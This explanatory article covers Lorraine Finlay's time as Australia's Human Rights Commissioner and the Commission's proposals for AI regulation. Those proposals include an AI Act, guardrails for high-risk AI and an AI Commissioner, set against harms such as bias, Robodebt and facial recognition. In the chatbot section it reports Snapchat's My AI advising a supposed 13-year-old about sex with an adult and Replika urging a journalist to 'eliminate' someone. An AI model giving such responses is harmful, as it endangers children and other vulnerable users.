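# Lorraine Finlay's human-rights case for regulating AI in Australia

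## Lorraine Finlay and the Australian Human Rights Commission

Lorraine Finlay was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 22 November 2021 until November 2026. She was one of several commissioners at the Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission), an independent statutory body that advises the federal government and handles discrimination complaints. She and the Commission asked for a dedicated statute on artificial intelligence (an AI Act), legally binding duties on those who develop or deploy AI that could seriously harm people (mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI), and an independent office to oversee both (an AI Commissioner). Her predecessor, Edward Santow, had already proposed an AI Safety Commissioner.

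### Career and appointment

Before joining the Australian Human Rights Commission, Finlay was a state prosecutor in Western Australia, worked at the High Court, and taught criminal, constitutional and international human rights law for over a decade, including at Murdoch University in Perth, according to the Commission's biographical page, *Human Rights Commissioner*. Her last post before the Commission was Senior Human Trafficking Specialist with the Australian Mission to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. OUTinPerth, an LGBTIQ+ news outlet, reported that she spent two years at the High Court as associate (a judge's legal assistant) to Dyson Heydon.

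Michaelia Cash, Attorney-General in Scott Morrison's centre-right government, announced the appointment in September 2021 and said Finlay would be responsible for "protecting and promoting traditional rights and freedoms in Australia". Critics objected within days, on quite different grounds.

Some criticisms concerned the appointment process. The government had not advertised the position, although successive governments had moved to open recruitment after criticism of Tim Wilson's hand-picked appointment as commissioner in 2013. In an open letter published by the Human Rights Law Centre, *Appointment of the New Human Rights Commissioner* (2021), academics, lawyers and advocates told Cash that appointing a commissioner this way threatened the Commission's independence and its "A" rating, the top grade that an international alliance gives to national human rights institutions. The signatories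 included two former Human Rights Commissioners, the AI researcher Toby Walsh, and Hugh de Kretser, then head of the Human Rights Law Centre, an advocacy organisation. In the centre's *Morrison government must commit to an open, merit-based selection process*, de Kretser said it did not prejudge Finlay's contribution. He later became Finlay's colleague as President of the Commission.

The signers had a point about the rating. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Guidelines for appointments to the Australian Human Rights Commission*, in March 2022 the alliance's accreditation committee put off renewing it for 18 months because the way Australia selected commissioners did not fully comply with the international standard. The Australian Human Rights Commission said the committee's feedback went back ten years and covered three appointments, not just Finlay's. Parliament responded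 with a law that requires advertised, merit-based selection and caps a commissioner's total service at seven years, as summarised in the Parliament of Australia's *Australian Human Rights Commission Legislation Amendment (Selection and Appointment) Bill 2022* (2022).

Other critics objected to her politics and published views. She had been president of the Liberal Party's women's council in Western Australia and had stood for the state's upper house. She had long criticised section 18C of the Racial Discrimination Act, which makes it unlawful to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate someone because of their race. She also opposed affirmative consent laws, which require people to take active steps to gain consent before sex. Grace Tame, an advocate for survivors of sexual assault and then Australian of the Year, called the appointment a "grave mistake", according to SBS's *Who is Lorraine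 Finlay, Australia's new Human Rights Commissioner?*. In an interview with ABC Radio National (2021), Mark Dreyfus, Labor's legal affairs spokesman, also objected to her description of a proposed Indigenous Voice to Parliament as "political segregation". The interviewer, Fran Kelly, said that the Institute of Public Affairs, a conservative think tank, had recommended her.

The objection most relevant to her later work came from Rodney Croome of the LGBTIQ+ group just.equal. In a 2018 submission to a federal inquiry on religious freedom, Finlay and her co-writers had argued that the law gave too much weight to anti-discrimination rules and too little to religion. Croome called this a "false and fear-based narrative" and asked the Commission not to give her the LGBTIQ+ portfolio.

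Finlay's supporters defended her in the dispute, which was not about technology. Cash rejected any suggestion that she would be less than a "fierce advocate for women", and Wilson, by then a Liberal member of parliament, said a human rights commissioner's job was to foster debate. The Law Council of Australia (2021), the national body of the legal profession, welcomed her experience and insight. Finlay replied that people could disagree about reforming consent law while sharing a commitment to protecting victims. Dreyfus called that reply more constructive.

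In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Lorraine Finlay commences term as Human Rights Commissioner*, Finlay said she would look first at COVID-19 pandemic restrictions, then concentrate on fundamental freedoms (speech, religion, movement, association) and on human trafficking and modern slavery. Technology was not among these priorities, but the Commission also gave her the lead on technology and human rights, along with business, emergency responses, and refugees and asylum seekers. Her AI work grew out of that portfolio.

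Finlay's departure drew less attention. Watson (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Dr Lorraine Finlay to leave Human Rights Commission*, that the Commission credited her with "world-first work on neurotechnology and freedom of thought", stronger protections against modern slavery, and "championing digital rights", and praised her "practical, people-centred approach". The Commission's summary, as Watson relayed it, did not mention an AI Act or an AI Commissioner. Watson did not name a successor.

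### What the Commission can and cannot do

Commissioners work mainly by persuasion. The Human Rights Commissioner holds office under the Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986 and has a duty to raise awareness of human rights and advocate for them. The Commission as a whole can also hold inquiries, make submissions to government and Parliament, and publish guidance. Its best-known inquiries include those into workplace sexual harassment and the forced removal of Indigenous children from their families.

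The Commission also receives and mediates thousands of complaints a year. For example, a job applicant who believes that an employer's screening software rejected her because of her disability can complain to the Commission free of charge. Its staff may investigate and bring the two sides together to conciliate, which can lead to an apology, a payment or a change to the software. If the employer will not settle, the Commission cannot decide who is right, so it closes the complaint. She may then sue in a federal court, which can order compensation. This limit on the Commission's power dates from 1995, when the High Court held that its predecessor could not make determinations with the force of court orders.

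Human rights complaints that fall outside discrimination law mostly concern acts of the federal government, and the process for them is weaker still. If conciliation fails, the Commission can report to the Attorney-General, who tables the report in Parliament, but the process does not lead to a court case.

The Commission cannot write binding rules for AI developers, require a company to test a product before release, or fine anyone. Its powers are closest to a regulator's in sex discrimination. Since December 2023 it has been able to issue compliance notices to employers that fail to take steps against sexual harassment, and to ask a court to enforce them. It has no comparable power over AI. Torrens, writing for Australia's Parliamentary Library, lists the Commission's limited legislative mandate among the foreign reviewers' concerns behind the 2022 deferral.

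These limits largely explain why the Commission asked for a separate AI Commissioner. Ministers do not have to follow the Commission's submissions, which state its own position, or Finlay's opinion pieces and interviews, which state hers.

### A country without a federal human rights act

Australia has no national statute that lists people's rights and lets them enforce those rights against the government. In a report to the United Nations, the Australian Government (2026) described rights as resting on the Constitution, legislation, institutions and the common law, which judges have built up case by case. The Constitution contains only a few express rights, including trial by jury for serious federal offences and a bar on federal laws that prohibit the free exercise of religion. Anti-discrimination statutes cover attributes such as race, sex, disability and age. The Australian Capital Territory,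 Victoria and Queensland have their own human rights acts, but these do not bind the federal government.

Each federal bill must also have a statement of compatibility with human rights. The Attorney-General's Department says this requirement encourages attention to rights while policy is being developed. Parliament can still pass a bill that is incompatible with human rights.

The Commission and many lawyers have campaigned for a federal human rights act. In *120+ UN Member States call on Australia to better protect human rights* (2026), Australian Lawyers for Human Rights describes Australia as the only Western liberal democracy without a national human rights framework. Several countries recommended such an act when the UN Human Rights Council reviewed Australia's record in January 2026. In July the government "noted" the recommendation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission (2026)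 explained commits it to nothing. The government accepted 128 of 332 recommendations overall, which the Commission called Australia's lowest rate since the reviews began.

This matters when someone proposes to write "human rights" into an AI law. The EU AI Act's reference to fundamental rights points to an existing charter that courts already interpret. An Australian drafter has no such charter, but could borrow the definition in the 2011 statute that created the compatibility statements, which refers to seven UN treaties. Ratified treaties do not give people enforceable rights in Australia until Parliament legislates, so the drafter would also have to specify who may complain, to whom, and what remedy they can get.

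Without those provisions, a person harmed by an AI system must rely on other laws. Discrimination law may apply, or administrative law if a government agency made the decision. Since June 2025 people have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. There may be no remedy for harms these laws don't cover, such as a platform's system quietly making lawful political speech harder to find. Parliament could fill this gap in an AI Act without passing a general human rights act, but the AI Act would then have to provide more of the protection itself.

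### The human-rights-based approach

Finlay and the Australian Human Rights Commission applied a human-rights-based approach to AI, which judges a system by its effects on rights recognised in law and by whether the people affected have a remedy. The first step is to identify the rights at stake. For example, the Commission's *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, on devices that record or alter brain activity, states that collecting neural data threatens privacy, manipulating thought processes threatens freedom of thought, and a device that works worse for some groups threatens equality. In *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia's AI Future*, Finlay (2026) named dignity, equality, privacy, free speech and democratic participation as the things to protect from AI. She also asked questions, including "Who bears the risk?" and "Can people understand and challenge decisions that affect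 them?"

Three terms describe how AI most often comes to affect those rights:

- **Automated decision-making** is the use of software to make, or largely determine, decisions about people. A program that cancels a welfare payment does this, and so does one that ranks job applicants so firmly that nobody reads past the first twenty.
- **Algorithmic bias** is systematic unfairness in a system's outputs, often inherited from its training data. If a company mostly hired men in the past, software that learns from its records may mark women down, even if nobody told it to consider sex.
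- **Automation bias** is people's tendency to accept a machine's output in place of their own judgement. This one sits in the human, and it weakens the obvious cure for the other problems: a caseworker who approves whatever the screen recommends is a poor safeguard.

A system that affects a right may still be permissible, because governments may limit most rights, including privacy and free expression. A few rights are absolute, such as freedom from torture and the freedom to hold one's own thoughts. Under international human rights law, any limit on the other rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Clear and accessible law must authorise it, it must serve a legitimate aim that no less intrusive measure would achieve, and the harm to the right must not outweigh what the measure achieves. Governments owe these duties directly, but companies generally owe them only as far as a statute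 imposes them, which is another reason the Commission wanted one.

An invented example shows how this differs from weighing only costs and benefits. A welfare agency uses software to find overpayments. The software recovers $40 million a year, costs $10 million to run, and wrongly accuses 2,000 people, each of whom suffers harm that an economist values at $1,000. The total harm is $2 million, so the net benefit is $28 million. Suppose having a trained officer check every case before a letter goes out would cost $5 million and prevent all the false accusations. The check would fail a simple cost-benefit test because it would cost more than the $2 million of harm it prevented.

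Applying the rights test instead means checking whether any statute lets the agency use people's data in this way and whether it could find the overpayments with less data. It also means checking whether the 2,000 are disproportionately people with disability or people who speak little English, and whether each of them can contest the accusation before losing money. The $5 million still counts, because proportionality takes account of burdens, but the agency cannot justify a wrong to one person merely by pointing to savings for everyone else.

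A defender of cost-benefit analysis could fairly reply that a more careful analyst can give extra weight to harms that fall on poor people, and can put a price on indignity as well as lost time. Others can check the resulting figures, whereas reasonable people can disagree about whether the same system is "proportionate".

Finlay's own record supports this. Her 2018 submission on religious freedom argued about how to balance two rights, and Croome, who also used the language of human rights, thought she had it backwards. Watson reported a similar disagreement within the Commission. Finlay supported giving the Lesbian Action Group an exemption from the Sex Discrimination Act so that it could hold events without transgender people, while the other commissioners then in office, working from the same statutes and treaties, opposed it.

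## The 2023 submission and the harms it warned of

In June 2023 the federal industry department published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI, asking which risks from AI existing law did not cover and whether the government should ban any uses outright. The Australian Human Rights Commission replied on 26 July with *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which made 47 recommendations. Many of them, including the call for an AI Commissioner, came from a 2021 report the Commission produced under Edward Santow. Much of the rest dealt with generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound). In a summary, *Australia Needs AI Regulation*, the Commission proposed checking how existing laws apply to AI, fixing them where they fall short, and passing an AI Act only for what they cannot cover.

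Most of the submission's examples of actual harm came from overseas. They show that such harms can happen, but not how common they are in Australia.

### Privacy and chatbots

The Commission began with privacy, which Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. Developers train AI on very large datasets that often include personal information, so they have a reason to collect as much of it as they can. The AI can infer things that people never disclosed, such as their health or politics. Removing names doesn't fully protect people's privacy, because others can sometimes work out who the records describe. Harmless-looking details such as browsing history also add up to an intimate profile, a process the Commission called the "mosaic effect".

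Privacy law relies heavily on consent, which the Commission thought too weak to protect people. In a 2020 survey by the Consumer Policy Research Centre, 76% of people thought it unfair for companies to make predictions about them from their personal information. Yet people keep using services they distrust, partly because they lack alternatives and cannot negotiate the terms. The Commission therefore wanted companies to carry more of the burden. It suggested two models, a duty to act in customers' best interests and a power for regulators to stop harmful uses of data much as they stop the sale of unsafe products. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a ministerial statement of July 2026, includes consultation on a second round of privacy reform.

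The Commission based its warnings about chatbots on a few alarming conversations. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old got Snapchat's My AI to advise them about having sex for the first time, with a 31-year-old. Replika, a companion app, advised an Italian journalist to "eliminate" someone who hated AI. The Commission asked for prolonged testing and for specific regulation to protect users from harmful responses. Three years later, the government was still planning its main response, a "Digital Duty of Care" that would require AI companies to build safety into their products.

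### Deepfakes, misinformation and free speech

Finlay had published her own warning, *‘Weaponised' AI an existential threat to truth, human rights* (Finlay, 2023), in *The Australian* on 15 May 2023. She imagined what the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984* could do with ChatGPT. Generative AI makes propaganda cheap to produce and hard to recognise. If people use chatbots instead of search engines, whoever controls the chatbots can build in bias or censorship. She saw this as an immediate threat to freedom of expression and thought.

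Her examples included a deepfake (a realistic fake video, image or recording of a real person) of Ukraine's President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. She also cited draft Chinese rules requiring generative AI content to reflect "core socialist values". So she feared governments controlling AI as well as people using it to deceive. She asked government and business to show leadership, but did not call for a new statute.

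The Commission's submission added evidence of more ordinary harms. A fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon had taken 85 points, or 0.3%, off the Dow Jones in four minutes. Scammers were cloning the voices of their victims' relatives, and by one estimate 90% of deepfakes were pornographic. Russia's Internet Research Agency reportedly had a monthly budget of US$1.25 million to interfere in the 2016 American election, and language models would make such campaigns cheaper. The Commission proposed a permanent taskforce on online manipulation, compulsory reporting by social media companies, research on detecting deepfakes, and digital literacy teaching. It also wanted a review of whether existing law could deal with harmful deepfakes.

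Parliament has since amended the law on sexual deepfakes. The August 2024 amendments clarified that the criminal offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers material created or altered with AI, according to the Australian Government's (2026) response to a Senate inquiry on AI.

Misinformation was harder. A draft bill of 2023 would have given the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the media regulator, more power to combat false content online. Finlay (2023), in *Why Misinformation Bill risks Freedoms it Aims to Protect*, set out four objections from the Commission's submission on the bill:

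- The definitions of misinformation, disinformation and harm were so broad that they could cover unpopular opinions.
- Content had only to be "reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm". The bill did not define serious harm or set a minimum contribution.
- Content authorised by the government was exempt, but content from the opposition was not. A minister's false claim could never count as misinformation, while a rebuttal could.
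- Platforms, and indirectly the regulator, would decide what to censor.

The exemption for government content is the hardest of these to defend. A revised bill in 2024 defined serious harm. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed the definition in *Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation Bill 2024* (2024), but still found the threshold too low and objected that platforms would no longer have to report how common false content was. It recommended that Parliament not pass the bill in that form. The government abandoned the bill that November.

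Finlay accepted that fighting misinformation would "realistically" involve some limits on content, as did the Commission in *Countering disinformation online*. She wanted any limits to come with precise definitions, transparency and outside scrutiny. Above all, she opposed letting any single body, public or private, decide what people may say. With the lawyer Žemyna Kuliukas, she later warned in *Combating misinformation* that well-meant rules risk improper censorship until countries broadly agree on what misinformation means. Most of the AI rules she supported avoid this problem. For example, a regulator can require a company to test its recruitment software for bias without ruling on whether anyone's opinion is true.

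Some of the Commission's own proposals do not avoid it. Recommendation 13 would make social media companies report "suspected misinformation and disinformation" to the government taskforce. The Commission defines misinformation to include honest mistakes, so companies would have to guess which posts were wrong and report them. It asked for free-speech safeguards, but described them only in general terms. Its supporting argument mentions only suspected interference, such as networks of fake accounts, and a duty to report only that would be much easier to defend. The proposed rule against "harmful" chatbot responses has a similar weakness, because the Commission did not define "harmful". A month later, Finlay criticised the misinformation bill for leaving harm so vague.

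### Bias in software and in the people who check it

The submission's evidence on algorithmic bias included two American cases. Amazon's tool for selecting job applicants, trained on the résumés of its mostly male software engineers, discriminated against women applying for technical jobs. Many hospitals used an algorithm trained on past health spending to find patients who needed extra care. Black patients had less money to spend on care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

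Such outcomes threaten the right to equality and may already be unlawful, but the Commission said that discrimination law is hard to apply to complex systems and that it is unclear who is liable. It asked for funding to write guidelines on complying with that law. It also said employers should not use AI to choose whom to dismiss unless the software can produce genuine reasons for the choice.

A human reviewer should catch these errors, but automation bias makes this less likely. The Australian Human Rights Commission mentioned drivers who had followed their GPS into the sea, and said that a "human in the loop" is not enough unless that person is trained and encouraged to question the machine. Finlay told The Guardian in *Use of AI could worsen racism and sexism in Australia* (2025) that the two biases together could make discrimination "so entrenched, we're perhaps not even aware that it's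 occurring".

To see how they compound, suppose screening software wrongly rejects 50 of every 1,000 qualified applicants without a disability, and 200 of every 1,000 with one. A careful recruiter who catches four errors in five leaves 10 and 40 people wrongly rejected. A recruiter who trusts the software and catches one error in ten leaves 45 and 180. The software is equally biased in both cases, but the trusting recruiter wrongly rejects 140 more people with disability. The company's records will also show that a human approved each decision, so an auditor may never suspect the software. If the company trains its next system on those records, it passes the bias on to that system.

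Finlay wanted legislation, with bias testing, audits and proper human review. Labor senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a former doctor and AI researcher, proposed a different remedy in the same article, during a debate over AI and productivity. She wanted to "free our own data" so developers could train models on data from a wide range of Australians, with payment for content creators and protection for sensitive data. She opposed a dedicated AI Act. Finlay replied that diverse data was "absolutely a good thing" but only part of the solution.

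Ananda-Rajah's remedy suits some kinds of bias. In her example, skin cancer screening, more photographs of dark skin should help a developer who has few, and bias testing alone cannot supply them. But more records of the same kind would not have fixed the Amazon or hospital systems, because Amazon's records accurately reflected a mostly male workforce and the hospital software used spending as a stand-in for medical need. Better data also doesn't make a reviewer more alert, and pooling health records increases the privacy risks that the Commission had described.

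Still, the two remedies are compatible, because the audits Finlay wanted would need representative Australian data. In March 2026 the Australian Government said it was exploring how to open valuable datasets for AI pilots, but was not considering a copyright exemption for text and data mining.

### The right to reasons

The Commission's main Australian evidence on automated decision-making was Robodebt, a federal scheme that began in 2015. Software compared the income that welfare recipients had declared to the tax office with what they had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. It treated any gap as undeclared income and generated a debt notice. Often the gap was false because the scheme spread a year's earnings evenly across every fortnight, so someone who had worked for six months and then lost the job seemed to have been earning all year. The scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000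 people as owing money, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). Santow and Sacher (2026) put the eventual cost to taxpayers at about $2 billion.

Robodebt threatened the right to social security. The Commission drew a wider lesson about remedies from it, that people can hardly contest a decision if they don't know how it was made. The Commission asked for different rules for government and business.

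| | Government agencies | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Tell people when AI materially contributed to a decision, and how to challenge it | Tell people when AI materially contributes to a decision about their legal or similarly significant rights |
| **Explanation** | Give reasons wherever the law already requires them, plus a technical explanation that an expert could check | Developers must build explanation functions into products that significantly affect people |
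| **Unexplainable systems** | Do not use them for administrative decisions | If the technology prevents a company from producing information that a court orders, the court may draw an adverse inference |
| **Accountability** | An independent tribunal can reconsider the decision on its merits | The law presumes the company liable for its automated decisions unless it shows otherwise |

The rules for business are weaker. Companies generally have no duty to explain their decisions, although in unfair dismissal cases the Fair Work Commission considers whether the employer had a valid reason. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported a right to request "meaningful information" about substantially automated decisions, and hoped Privacy Act reform would address this. But none of its recommendations aimed directly at business would entitle a rejected loan applicant to reasons. It acknowledged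 that some complex systems cannot easily generate explanations and that smaller firms might struggle with the cost.

Robodebt is imperfect evidence for a ban on unexplainable AI, because its arithmetic was simple and such a ban would not have stopped it. A clear notice showing how income was averaged would have helped more, since recipients could have seen what to dispute.

The law has moved slowly since 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) lists 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, with uneven safeguards. The department finished consulting on a common framework in January 2025, and in July 2026 the government made the Attorney-General responsible for developing one. That September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill that would require transparency, human oversight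 and rights of review, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported, but the government was unlikely to support it.

Meanwhile, agencies have automated more decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* described a tool, mandatory since November 2025, that sets how much aged care funding a person can get. Human assessors collected the data but could not override the result, and the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool's result, but the lower house had not passed it by July 2026. The privacy regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

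A general duty to disclose automated decision-making starts on 10 December 2026 under a 2024 law, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the privacy regulator. Covered organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what kinds of decisions the programs make or substantially assist, according to the law firm Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*. A customer will be able to learn that her bank automates loan decisions, but the duty doesn't require the bank to tell her that software rejected her application, or why.

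### Facial recognition

The Commission called for a temporary halt to some uses of facial recognition. It thought the technology threatened privacy, freedom of assembly and expression, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. People may stay away from a lawful protest if the police can identify everyone there. Errors are also more common for women and people from minority racial groups, and police had already arrested people after false matches.

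It acknowledged that the technology could also help people. In 2018 police in Delhi used it to reunite nearly 3,000 missing children with their parents in four days. Two years later Indian authorities used the same technology to help arrest people protesting against a citizenship law. The Commission called this kind of expansion "function creep".

The Commission wanted federal, state and territory laws on facial recognition and other biometric technology, covering decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect and uses with a high risk to human rights, such as policing. It also wanted a moratorium on those uses until the laws took effect. Using biometrics to unlock a phone would remain legal. It is less clear whether the moratorium would cover a camera that scans a crowd without leading to a decision about anyone. The recommendation seems to include it as a high-risk use, but the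 Commission's explanation limits the moratorium to decisions that affect people's significant rights. That narrower reading would leave out much of the surveillance that might deter protesters.

Parliament passed the Identity Verification Services Act in December 2023. It restricts the federal government's face-matching services, allowing them to search for one face among many only to protect people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover police. It does not govern systems run by shops or police forces. The Privacy Act can still apply to shops. In September 2025 the Privacy Commissioner found that Kmart had breached it by scanning customers' faces to detect refund fraud.

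### Neurotechnology

The submission also covered devices that read or alter brain activity. The Australian Human Rights Commission followed it with a background paper, *Protecting Cognition*, in March 2024 and a full report, *Peace of mind*, in 2025.

AI threatens mental privacy, a person's control over what others can learn from their brain, because it can interpret brain signals. The Commission described an experiment in which people listened to a recording inside a brain scanner while AI translated their brain activity into text. Most of the words were out of place, but the text kept the gist of the recording. Consumer headsets are very different from brain scanners, but companies already sell devices that collect brainwave data. In *The next hack target isn't your phone, it's your mind*, Finlay cited a study of 30 such companies, 24 of which could sell users' data under their existing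 privacy practices.

Freedom of thought is also at risk, though the evidence of direct control comes from animals. Researchers have used brain implants to make mice eat against their will. For humans, Finlay was more immediately concerned about political campaigns using brain data to tailor messages to voters' subconscious responses.

The Commission recommended explicit legal protection for neural data and a ban on using it for political or consumer marketing. It also recommended banning neurotechnology at work, except to address the most serious safety risks in high-risk industries, and suspending its use in criminal justice until the Australian Law Reform Commission had held an inquiry. Under the recommendations, a specialist agency would set safety standards for consumer devices.

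## The 2024 proposal for an AI Act, mandatory guardrails and an AI Commissioner

In January 2024 the government accepted that voluntary commitments from companies would not do enough to prevent harm from AI. That September it released proposed binding rules for public comment in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024).

### The government's proposals paper

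The department wanted the guardrails to cover any system whose intended or foreseeable use is high-risk. An organisation would judge this by considering the risk of harm to:

- a person's rights under Australian or international human rights law, if nothing justifies the harm
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar weight, such as access to housing or credit
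- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

It would then consider how severe and widespread the harm could be. The department classed software as high-risk if it decides whether a job applicant is suitable, but not if it fills in payroll forms from attendance records.

The guardrails would also cover general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-4, which people can use or adapt for many purposes. The department proposed to include every such model because nobody can foresee all of those purposes. It also asked about narrower definitions, such as one based on a threshold for the computing power used in training.

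Developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who use it to provide a product or service, would share ten duties:

1. Publish an accountability process with clear roles.
2. Identify and reduce risks.
3. Secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test it before release and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure people can understand it, oversee it and step in.
6. Tell people when AI makes or informs decisions about them or is talking to them, and try to label AI-generated content.
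7. Give the people affected a way to complain or challenge a result.
8. Share information about risks with other companies in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
10. Certify compliance before release.

The department left open whether developers could certify themselves. It also did not choose between three ways of making the duties law.

| Legal route | How it would work | Who would enforce it | Main drawback, according to the department |
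|---|---|---|---|
| **Amend existing laws** | Each agency adds the guardrails to its own statutes | Existing regulators | Rules would differ between sectors and arrive at different times |
| **Framework legislation** | One statute defines high-risk AI and the guardrails, which bind nobody until other statutes refer to them | Existing regulators, using existing penalties | Many developers would remain outside the regulators' reach |
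| **AI Act** | One statute imposes the duties across the economy | An independent AI regulator, alongside existing ones | Duties could overlap with existing law, and setting up a regulator takes time and money |

### The Commission's answer

In its submission of 4 October 2024, *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings*, the Australian Human Rights Commission made eight recommendations, accepting most of this scheme and seeking stronger protection for rights. It welcomed the use of human rights as a test of high risk. Because Australia has no federal human rights act, the Commission wanted the definition of high risk to refer expressly to both domestic law and international obligations.

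The department had asked whether to define high risk by principles or by a list of uses. The Commission wanted both, because principles can cover uses nobody has thought of yet, while businesses can see from a list what the law covers. It proposed listing AI that makes decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal. Lists can also cover harmless tools, which is why the EU AI Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The department suggested that Australia might need similar exemptions, but the Commission did not discuss them.

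The Commission also asked for a category of banned uses, giving social scoring, sexual deepfakes and facial recognition as examples. Social scoring, in which a government or company rates people on their personal, financial and political conduct, is the clearest example. Criminal law already covers sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. An AI Act could go further and stop companies from selling software designed to make them, but the Commission did not make that argument, and its definition of the material did not mention consent. Facial recognition fits the category poorly, because the Commission called it an unacceptable risk but asked only for the same moratorium as in 2023. It supported in principle a model law from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, where Santow now worked.

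Another recommendation would add human rights to the risk-management duty. This resembles a human rights impact assessment, a structured review of how a system could affect people's rights, ideally done before anyone uses it. In 2021 the Commission had recommended a law requiring such assessments before government agencies used AI to make administrative decisions. An agency would check that the system complied with international human rights law, that legislation authorised it, and that people could properly review its decisions, according to evidence in *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report. The October submission did not use the term, but it would have extended much of the idea to business by requiring developers and deployers to consider effects on human rights and justify any limits on them.

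The difficulty is who would judge the justification. The Commission's example of a justification was a public interest that outweighs the harm to a person's rights, and a company could easily persuade itself that its product meets that test. The department had used the stricter test of necessity and proportionality to explain its human rights principle. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare advocacy body, told the Senate committee that impact assessments would need more detailed standards than Australia's existing AI ethics principles.

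Under the complaints duty, deployers would have to give people "sufficient information" to contest a decision. The Commission also wanted that information to be understandable and accessible. This would stop a bank from answering a customer with pages of code, but it would not make an opaque model explainable. Finlay went further before a parliamentary inquiry in December, saying that nobody should use AI for a decision if it cannot provide reasons, Dudley-Nicholson reported in *An AI cop could help keep tech in check, inquiry hears*.

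The Australian Human Rights Commission preferred an AI Act to the other legal routes because it wanted consistent rules. It had been more cautious in May, when its submission to the Senate committee, *Adopting AI in Australia* (2024), recommended strengthening existing laws first and adding AI-specific legislation "if necessary". The Commission did not explain the change. One plausible reason is that the department had since described gaps in existing law, which was the Commission's condition for supporting AI-specific legislation.

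Even in October, the Australian Human Rights Commission called an AI Act "neither a panacea nor a timely solution". It wanted the government to keep passing narrower reforms in the meantime, such as the recent one on deepfakes. It also noted that most of the 38 recommendations in its 2021 report had not been implemented, and asked for clear timelines. The government later dropped the mandatory guardrails.

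### The Senate committee

The Senate had set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024. Besides the advice on legislation, the Commission's May submission made five recommendations to it:

- Put human rights at the centre of AI development and use.
- Create an AI Commissioner.
- Look for ways to identify and disrupt AI-generated disinformation and foreign interference.
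- Support independent research to help counter interference through social media.
- Work with companies to understand and reduce AI's effect on the climate.

The Commission based its climate recommendation on weak evidence. It cited a 2019 estimate that training one large language model emits about 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide, equal to 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. But that estimate was for an automated search for a model's design, which uses far more energy than an ordinary training run.

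Finlay also gave evidence to the committee, saying it was "absolutely critical" for any AI legislation to make clear who is legally liable for harm. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, explained that this is hard because one company may build the model, another the service that connects to it, and a third the application that people use. In 2023 the Commission proposed presuming companies liable for their automated decisions, which would be one answer, but it did not repeat the proposal in October.

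The committee agreed with the Commission on the main questions. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), published in November, recommended an AI Act that would define high risk through principles and a non-exhaustive list. The list would name general-purpose models, and the definition would cover AI that affects people's rights at work. The committee also supported a right to request meaningful information about substantially automated decisions.

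The committee did not recommend an AI Commissioner by name, but the AI Act option included an independent regulator. The committee separately supported a body to monitor automated decisions in government services, as the Robodebt royal commission had recommended.

Two senators from the opposition Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed in *Dissenting report*. They would accept an AI Act only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not, because they expected it to reduce productivity. They thought a list would be redundant if the principles were good enough. They also objected to treating all AI at work as high-risk, though the majority had recommended this only for AI that affects workers' rights. But they called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace".

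The Australian Greens, by contrast, were disappointed that the committee had not recommended an overarching strategy to bring Australia into line with places such as Europe and California. The Australian Government did not table its response until 1 April 2026.

### The AI Commissioner

In a media interview on 25 May 2023, two months before the Commission's submission on the harms of AI, Finlay took up Santow's 2021 proposal for an AI Commissioner. Henning (2023) reported in *Generative AI prompts Australian human-rights commissioner to renew demands for regulator* that she wanted a commissioner to regulate the use of AI and give guidance on its risks. She argued that slow progress on legislation made the role more necessary.

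In its October submission, the Australian Human Rights Commission described an independent statutory office that would advise organisations on complying with the law and ethical standards, help existing regulators deal with AI, and educate the public. It did not say who would choose the commissioner or when a government could remove them. Those details largely determine how independent an office is, as the dispute over Finlay's appointment had shown.

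Finlay made her case again on 4 December 2024 (Parliament of Australia, *Public hearings*) to a joint parliamentary committee examining AI in the public sector. She said a commissioner would monitor and enforce the rules, help set restrictions, educate the public, and help organisations benefit from AI. A few months later, the committee recommended in its report a framework for AI use across government, according to GovTech Review's *Audit Committee recommends whole-of-government framework for AI use* (2025).

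These descriptions leave it unclear how much power the office would have. In May 2024 the Commission wrote of a body "tasked with assisting the broad adoption of AI". In October it said a regulator should do more than monitor and enforce, which implies that the commissioner would do both, but it gave details only about advice and education. Finlay told the December hearing that the commissioner would enforce the rules, but in the reported evidence she did not explain how. The Commission did not specify in its 2024 submissions whether the commissioner could demand documents, fine a company, take a product off the market or decide a complaint.

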